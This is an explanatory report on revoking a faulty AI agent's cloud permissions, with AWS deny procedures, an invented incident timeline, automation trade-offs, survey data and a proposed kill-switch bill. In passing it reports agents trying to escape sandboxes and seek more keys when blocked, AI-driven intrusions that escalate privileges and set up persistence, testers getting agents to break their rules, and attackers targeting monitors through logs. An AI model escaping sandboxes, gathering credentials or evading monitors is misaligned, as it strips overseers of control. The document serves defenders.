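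### What a complete revocation requires

Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem*, an opinion article on the ConnectWise case, proposes that companies test in advance whether they know which application identities exist and what each can reach, whether any access remains after a disconnection, and whether they can restore the service safely. It argues that companies should rely on their own logs and real attempts to gain access, not on a supplier's statement. The ConnectWise case supports this, because the supplier had cancelled its own credentials correctly and still couldn't tell whether its customers were safe.

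The administrator first has to find every identity the agent may have affected. The search starts with the agent's own identity and widens in rounds:

```
S(0)   = the agent's own identity
S(n+1) = S(n), plus every identity that a member of S(n)
         created, changed, started or had a credential for
```

Suppose the invoice agent created a user called `export-script` and started a nightly job under a role called `report-job`. The first round of the search adds these two identities. If the job has read a password for the payroll database, the second round adds the payroll user. The search ends when a round adds nothing new.

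This works only if the company keeps an inventory with enough detail. For each identity, it should include:

- its permanent identifier as well as its display name, since ConnectWise's older installations appeared under a different product name;
- an owner who can say which changes are legitimate, and someone who can disable it at any hour;
- every secret, certificate, key and federation trust, with its identifier and expiry date;
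- its roles, group memberships, owners and consent grants, and any resource policies that name it;
- the jobs and machines it can start and the identities they use;
- the databases and outside services where it has a login, and the keys with which it can sign links.

The company needs a copy of this inventory from before the incident. Without one, an investigator can see that an application has three secrets but can't tell that it should have only two.

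Investigators have to get the history from the audit log. In its guide for customers, ConnectWise asks them to record who made each change, what it affected, whether it succeeded and which settings it altered. ConnectWise also treats a sign-in attempt, a successful sign-in, a configuration change and access to data as separate findings, because none of them proves that the next occurred. For an agent, the log should also cover reads of secrets, the use of signed links, database connections, and sign-ins by programs, which Entra lists separately from those by people. The log has to go back to when the agent first received access, or at least to the start of the suspicious activity, and investigators should note any gaps.

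The revocation is complete when the administrator has blocked, removed or cleared every identity the search found, replaced every exposed secret, and closed the remaining jobs, links and connections. For each blocked identity, a test request with its old credentials should fail. ConnectWise warns that completing a checklist doesn't guarantee that a tenant was unaffected.

If the log has gaps, the search may miss an identity. The company then has to replace every credential the agent could have reached during those gaps and rebuild any system where the agent had administrator access. Until it does, the company can reasonably say that it has blocked the agent's known access, but not that the revocation is complete.

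## Carrying out a revocation during an incident

A full search for any access the agent still has can take weeks, but the harm has to stop within minutes. The responder therefore starts with the measure that cuts off most of the agent's access, then closes the remaining routes.

### The order of the steps

The AWS procedure for cutting off a compromised employee begins with a deny in a prepared SCP and removes the person's roles and sessions later. The same order works for an agent, with extra steps for the program itself:

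1. Apply a prepared deny at a level the agent can't change. It covers current and future sessions, so the harm stops while the responder deals with everything else.
2. Stop new sessions. If the responder ended the existing sessions first, the agent could start another.
3. Invalidate the sessions already issued. The agent then stays blocked even if somebody removes the deny too early.
4. Stop the running process and cut off its network access. This ends database connections and other access that IAM doesn't check.
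5. Replace exposed secrets. An agent that still had access could read the new ones too.
6. Confirm in the audit log that the cloud is refusing the agent's requests.
7. Restore the service in stages.

If responders end the process before applying the deny, many platforms will automatically restart it with all its old permissions. Applying the deny first also gives responders time to copy the machine's memory before ending the process.

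The agent's process shouldn't keep running for long, though. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at AWS, has seen agents respond to impossible tasks by trying to break out of their sandboxes and looking for more keys, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*. He was describing defenders' agents, but denying an agent's permissions also makes its task impossible, so it may react the same way. If the agent has access outside IAM, a second responder should isolate its machine while the first works on the sessions.

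The responder should also start checking the logs for the agent's refused requests right after step 1, because the agent stops making requests when its process ends. The responder should then test the old credentials again at step 6.

### The invoice agent, minute by minute

Suppose the invoice agent on AWS starts deleting originals at 5 files a second. A backup job on the same virtual machine uses the same role. The company logs every deletion and has already written an SCP with a placeholder for the role. The times below are invented, including the one minute the deny takes to reach Frankfurt.

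| Time | What happens | Originals deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent starts deleting originals | 0 |
| 14:04 | An alarm on the number of deletions alerts the administrator | 1,200 |
| 14:09 | The administrator traces the requests to the agent's role and finds that the files aren't duplicates | 2,700 |
| 14:10 | The administrator puts the role's identifier into the SCP | 3,000 |
| 14:11 | The deny takes effect, and AWS refuses the deletions | 3,300 |
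| 14:12 | The administrator removes the entry that lets EC2 assume the role | 3,300 |
| 14:13 | A colleague isolates the machine, leaving one connection for investigators, and closes the agent's database connections | 3,300 |
| 14:20 | The administrator presses the revoke button, after allowing time for the trust policy change to spread | 3,300 |
| 14:25 | The colleague copies the machine's memory and disk, then ends the agent's process | 3,300 |
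| 14:40 | The colleague replaces a database password that the agent had read | 3,300 |
| 15:00 | The administrator tests a copy of the old credentials and searches the log for successful requests after 14:11 | 3,300 |
| 15:30 | The backup job restarts on another machine, under its own role | 3,300 |

Detection and decision account for 3,000 of the 3,300 deletions. The backup job also lost access for 79 minutes.

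At 15:00 the administrator filters the log by the agent's role. A successful request after 14:11 would mean that the deny hadn't reached some region or didn't cover that request. Log records can arrive several minutes late, so the administrator should repeat the search later. The log shows AWS requests but not what the agent did through its database connections, which the administrator needs to check separately in the database.

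The deny stays in place overnight, so that every session the agent opened expires first.

Eurasia Review recommends reconnecting a service only after proof that unauthorised grants are gone, essential data is intact, and the replacement can do a real task with only the permissions it needs. The company first restores the 3,300 files and corrects whatever caused the deletions. The agent then returns under a new role that can only read invoices. After a day without problems, the agent may write to the company's books again. Permission to delete comes last, and the company might instead let the agent move files to a holding folder.

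The company should also record what it missed during the interruption. No backups ran between 14:11 and 15:30, so any file created and lost in that period is gone. ConnectWise acknowledged a similar gap between its last successful backup before its shutdown and the first one afterwards.

### How fast recent intrusions have moved

Taking ten minutes to detect an intrusion and decide how to respond would be too slow against some recent intruders. On 28 November 2025, an intruder used AWS keys from public storage and had administrator access eight minutes later. Brucato and Clark (2026), of the security company Sysdig, describe in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* how the intruder rewrote an existing function that ran with administrator rights to create a key for an administrator. The intruder then used 14 sessions across six roles, and five IAM users. Blocking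 the original key after ten minutes would have stopped only one of these routes. Brucato and Clark infer the intruder's use of AI from the speed and style of the code and from references to accounts and a code repository that don't exist.

AWS recorded an even faster sequence in 2026 on a decoy system that offered fake credentials. An agent tested the credentials within ten seconds of taking them. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about a quarter of them less than half a second apart, and set up scheduled tasks to keep its access. Computertrends reports that AWS has only moderate confidence that the agent was autonomous.

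Other figures cover whole campaigns and are much longer:

- In the second quarter of 2026, an intruder used several AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials from a victim's cloud in under six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).
- In July, Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reported on a lone intruder who used AI to complete in 72 hours an attack that would normally take weeks.
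- On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI-driven attack tool. Some intruders who used it went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that this was the fastest case, not an average.

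An intrusion can also combine long gaps with very short bursts. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes one that lasted 16 days but included 56 AWS calls in 141 milliseconds. No revocation could interrupt a burst like that, but denying access on the first day could have prevented most of the intrusion.

The attackers in all these cases were outsiders who had to find credentials and gain further rights. A company's own agent already has its permissions, so it may do damage with its first request. The eight-minute case also suggests that creating a key for another user is among the actions that deserve the fastest response, because the agent will soon have access that a deny on its own role won't affect.

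### Automating the deny

AWS recommends automating every step of its employee procedure that doesn't require the console. For an agent, the deny is the most valuable step to automate. AWS's activity log records the deletions, an alarm counts them, and EventBridge, AWS's service for routing events, passes the alarm to a small function. The function then does roughly this:

```
if one agent's role deletes more than 500 files in 2 minutes:
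    add the role to the prepared SCP
    record the time, the role and the reason
    alert the administrator
```

If the function had acted on the 14:04 alarm and the deny had again taken a minute, the agent would have deleted 1,500 files instead of 3,300. The administrator would still have had to investigate, but the agent could have done no more damage to the files in the meantime.

The function needs permission to edit an SCP, so a fault in it could block a large part of the company. It should run in an account that no agent can reach and accept only roles on a list of agents, which must leave out the responders' roles. If the function can add roles to the SCP but not remove them, a false "all clear" can't restore access. Anyone who can trigger the alarm deliberately can still stop the company's agents.

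Detecting a misbehaving agent is often harder than blocking it. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that an agent that pays a supplier twice uses a valid login, so its activity looks to security tools like an authorised user doing an authorised task. Counting deletions avoids this problem because the count doesn't depend on whether each one was authorised. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests watching for sudden rises in call rates, unusually large data transfers and repeated refusals.

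AWS also offers an AI agent that investigates alerts from GuardDuty, its threat detection service, and can send the results to EventBridge. However, InfoQ (2026) reports that the preview version allows only 10 investigations per account per day and 100 in total. InfoQ considers this enough to build a prototype but too few to respond automatically at normal alert volumes.

### Blocking, asking or logging

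An alarm can block the agent immediately, ask a person whether to block it, or only leave a record. Let *q* be the chance that the alarm is genuine, *h* the harm per minute, and *F* the cost of stopping a healthy agent. A person takes *t* minutes to approve the block, and somebody reads the log after *T* minutes. The expected costs of the three policies, leaving out the harm before the alarm, are:

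```
automatic block:  (1 - q) x F
human approval:   q x h x t
logging only:     q x h x T
```

An automatic block costs less than human approval when *q* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *ht*). If deletions cost $10,000 an hour, as in the earlier example, the six minutes from alarm to deny cost $1,000. If a false stop costs $250, the automatic block costs less when the alarm is right more than 20 per cent of the time. If the agent instead handled urgent payments and a false stop cost $9,000, the threshold would be 90 per cent.

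Logging alone is much more expensive if the harm continues. If 20 per cent of alarms are genuine, the average cost is $200 under either of the other policies and $36,000 under logging alone when nobody reads the log for 18 hours. Logging suits actions that do little harm or that the company can easily reverse.

"Human approval" can also mean that the agent's action waits until a person allows it. A slow answer then delays the work but does no further harm. The calculation above assumes instead that the agent keeps acting until a person approves the block.

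Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. It reported that 11 per cent automatically block the action, 38 per cent require human approval and 24 per cent require a log entry. The published summary doesn't break down the remaining 27 per cent or specify whether an action that needs approval is held until it is approved, so the 38 per cent could include companies with strong protection and companies with very little.

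The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit organisation, conducted the survey online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security products for agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire, while CSA's analysts interpreted the answers. The respondents worked at organisations of various sizes and locations, but CSA doesn't say they were randomly sampled. They described their own practices, and the survey didn't test what their systems do. The results are reasonable evidence that automatic blocking was uncommon among the respondents, but 11 per cent isn't a reliable estimate for companies in general.

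In the January CSA survey, 65 per cent of respondents reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. A second CSA survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which another security vendor commissioned, put the share with a security incident involving an agent at 47 per cent. The difference could come from the wording of the questions or from who answered.

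In the January survey, 82 per cent of respondents had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year. A function that applies a prepared deny only to the roles on its list can't stop an agent that nobody has listed.

### Restricting an agent by degrees

The responder doesn't have to choose between full access and none. Taking away the invoice agent's ability to change things, while letting it read, reduces the cost of a false alarm and makes an automatic response easier to justify. This statement in a policy on its role would do that for the routes mentioned earlier:

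```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "s3:Put*",
    "s3:Delete*",
    "lambda:Invoke*",
    "iam:*",
    "sts:AssumeRole"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The first two lines of the action list block the agent from deleting files, overwriting them or setting rules that make them expire. The remaining lines stop it from calling an AWS function to do those things, changing permissions or assuming another role. The list doesn't cover every AWS service, so an agent with broad permissions could still change a database, for instance. An agent with a short, known set of permissions is much easier to restrict this way.

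A company could arrange the response in stages:

| Sign of trouble | Restriction | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual rate of requests | Limit the rate at the tool gateway | All its work, more slowly |
| Unexpected deletions or changes | Deny writes | Read files and prepare work for approval |
| Unusually large downloads | Deny reads of sensitive data | Work on other data |
| An attempt to create keys or change policies | Deny everything and isolate the machine | Nothing in the cloud |

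If the agent may be leaking data, the responder has to deny reads or cut off the network before removing write access, because the agent can send what it reads to an outside address without writing anything to the company's storage.

### Half-finished work

Suppose the agent handles each invoice by entering the amount in the books and then marking the invoice as processed. If the deny takes effect between these two steps, the invoice still looks new, so the agent enters the amount again when it resumes.

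A deny that spreads gradually can block an agent's first request but allow its second, because the first may reach a server that already has the deny and the second a server that doesn't. If the first request was meant to record an invoice's amount in the books and the second marks the invoice as processed, the invoice is marked as processed although its amount is missing. IAM doesn't prevent this because it checks each request separately.

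The deny also blocks the agent's own clean-up code, so a person or a separate program with its own role has to compare the books with the invoices before the agent resumes work. This is much easier if the agent's software records each step under the invoice number and checks that record before repeating a step.

When the harm is slow, the responder can avoid leaving an inconsistent record by giving the agent no new invoices and applying the deny after it finishes the current one. A separate program should enforce a time limit, such as 30 seconds, because a faulty agent may never finish. If the agent is deleting data rapidly, it is usually better to apply the deny immediately, because an inconsistent record is a smaller loss than another 30 seconds of deletions.

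Eurasia Review warns that aggressive automatic revocation can itself cause damage, and argues that rehearsals should include a way to operate without the disconnected service and an agreed way for people to make the decision. If the invoice agent is disconnected, staff could enter urgent invoices by hand. The decision process should give every responder on duty authority to stop the agent, and name one person who can restart it.

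### Other ways to stop an agent

| Method | Who can do it | How fast | How precisely | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking IAM permissions | Cloud administrator | Usually seconds to minutes, but over an hour for some tokens | From one action to a whole organisation | Access that IAM doesn't check |
| Ending the process | Whoever runs the machine or agent platform | Seconds | One agent, if it has its own process | Copied credentials, jobs elsewhere and automatic restarts |
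| Isolating the network | Cloud or network administrator | Seconds for new connections, but open ones may continue | One machine and everything on it | Jobs and credentials on other machines |
| Blocking calls at a tool gateway | Whoever runs the gateway | At the next call | One agent, tool or kind of call | Calls that don't pass through the gateway |
| Suspending model access | The company or the model's provider | Usually at the next model call | One agent, if it has its own key | Scripts and jobs already running |

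Ending the process is enough for many faults. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells tools for managing agents, says a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop than carrying out an attack. His company's product isolates and restarts one agent without shutting down the rest. If an agent has only wasted computing time, its operator may not need to change its permissions.

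Isolating a machine from the network blocks its traffic, including traffic that IAM doesn't control. But on AWS, changing a machine's firewall rules doesn't always end connections that are already open, so the responder may also have to close them at the other end. Isolation affects every program on the machine and can cut off the investigators unless they leave themselves a way in.

A tool gateway is a program between an agent and its tools that inspects each call. It can make finer distinctions than IAM. For example, a gateway could allow the invoice agent to delete a file only if an identical copy exists, but an IAM policy can't compare two files. Changes to the gateway's rules also take effect at once, because there are no distant copies of the rules to update. The gateway protects the company only if the agent can't bypass it, and an agent with a shell and its own cloud credentials usually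 can.

Suspending model access stops the agent from choosing new actions, but if the model has already written and started a script that deletes files, the script will keep running. The agent's software may also switch to another model. If the suspension relies on deleting an API key, it may take effect late, as in Leon's tests of Google keys. An agent that calls its model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models, usually needs IAM permission for those calls. If it uses the same role for its model and its tools, attaching AWSDenyAll to that role blocks both.

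The best two responses to prepare for a faulty agent with cloud credentials are revoking its permissions with a deny policy and ending its process. The policy still applies if the agent restarts or has copied its credentials, and ending the process stops whatever the agent was doing outside IAM.

### Whether revocation comes too late

Some practitioners see rogue agents as an access-control problem that existing tools can handle. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to list their agents, give each workload an identity and use the cloud's own controls to limit or revoke its access. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that existing defences still work against AI-enabled attacks, although the attacks come faster.

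In SC Media, Garrett Gross of Portnox, an access-control company, also argues that recent incidents happened because agents had more reach than anyone intended. But he objects to relying on a kill switch, which he says is late because "the model has already acted". He wants companies to check every request against the agent's identity, condition and context, and to revoke access automatically when the agent's behaviour breaks a policy.

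IAM already evaluates every request, so checking more often wouldn't have saved the invoices. The agent's role permitted it to delete files, so AWS correctly allowed each deletion. Preventing the first loss would have required either a narrower permission or a check on whether the file was a duplicate.

Other practitioners want checks of that second kind. Phipps's company compares agents' reasoning and messages with approved behaviour and allows or refuses the work. In his example, it would catch a flight-booking agent that tries to order computers. Ariel Assaraf of Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, argues for policies that explain each rule's reason and priority, and for an audit of every action. Rules given to the agent may not be enough. In one project for a professional services firm, human testers from Scale AI got agents to break their rules 68 per cent of the time during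 a task with several exchanges.

Such checks also have weaknesses. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, which evaluates AI safety, told IT Brew that monitoring is becoming harder and that an attacker can target a monitor through the logs it reads. Assaraf adds that people often don't know why an agent did something. Checks also delay every action and will sometimes block legitimate ones.

Most of these people sell some version of the control they recommend, and none cites a test comparing the two approaches. The better choice depends largely on whether the company can undo a single harmful action. If its storage keeps old versions of deleted files, and the agent can't remove those versions, a deny that arrives after 11 minutes leaves some restoration work but no lasting loss. The company can't retrieve customers' data once an agent has published it, so publishing needs a check beforehand. In the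 January survey, 53 per cent of respondents divided tasks in a similar way, letting agents act alone on low-risk ones and having people review riskier ones.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to halt them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

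The draft of 13 July, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. A company falls under it only if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to make rules that require these companies to be able to:

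- stop the system from running;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. After certain serious incidents, it could order a company to act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company would carry out the order itself, without giving the government direct access to its servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

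These duties concern access to the model, and the draft doesn't mention the permissions customers give agents in their own cloud accounts. If the invoice agent's model came from a covered developer, an order could stop the agent from choosing new actions. But the agent's role would keep its permissions, and a script the agent had already started could keep deleting files. The customer would still have to revoke those permissions.

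AWS, Microsoft or Google could fall under the bill as a provider of a covered model, but the draft doesn't require any of them to change customers' IAM policies. The closest provision is a duty to notify the model's operators and users of an emergency order as far as practicable. A company could apply its own deny rule when it receives that notice.

The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it, because its definition of an incident excludes structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model.
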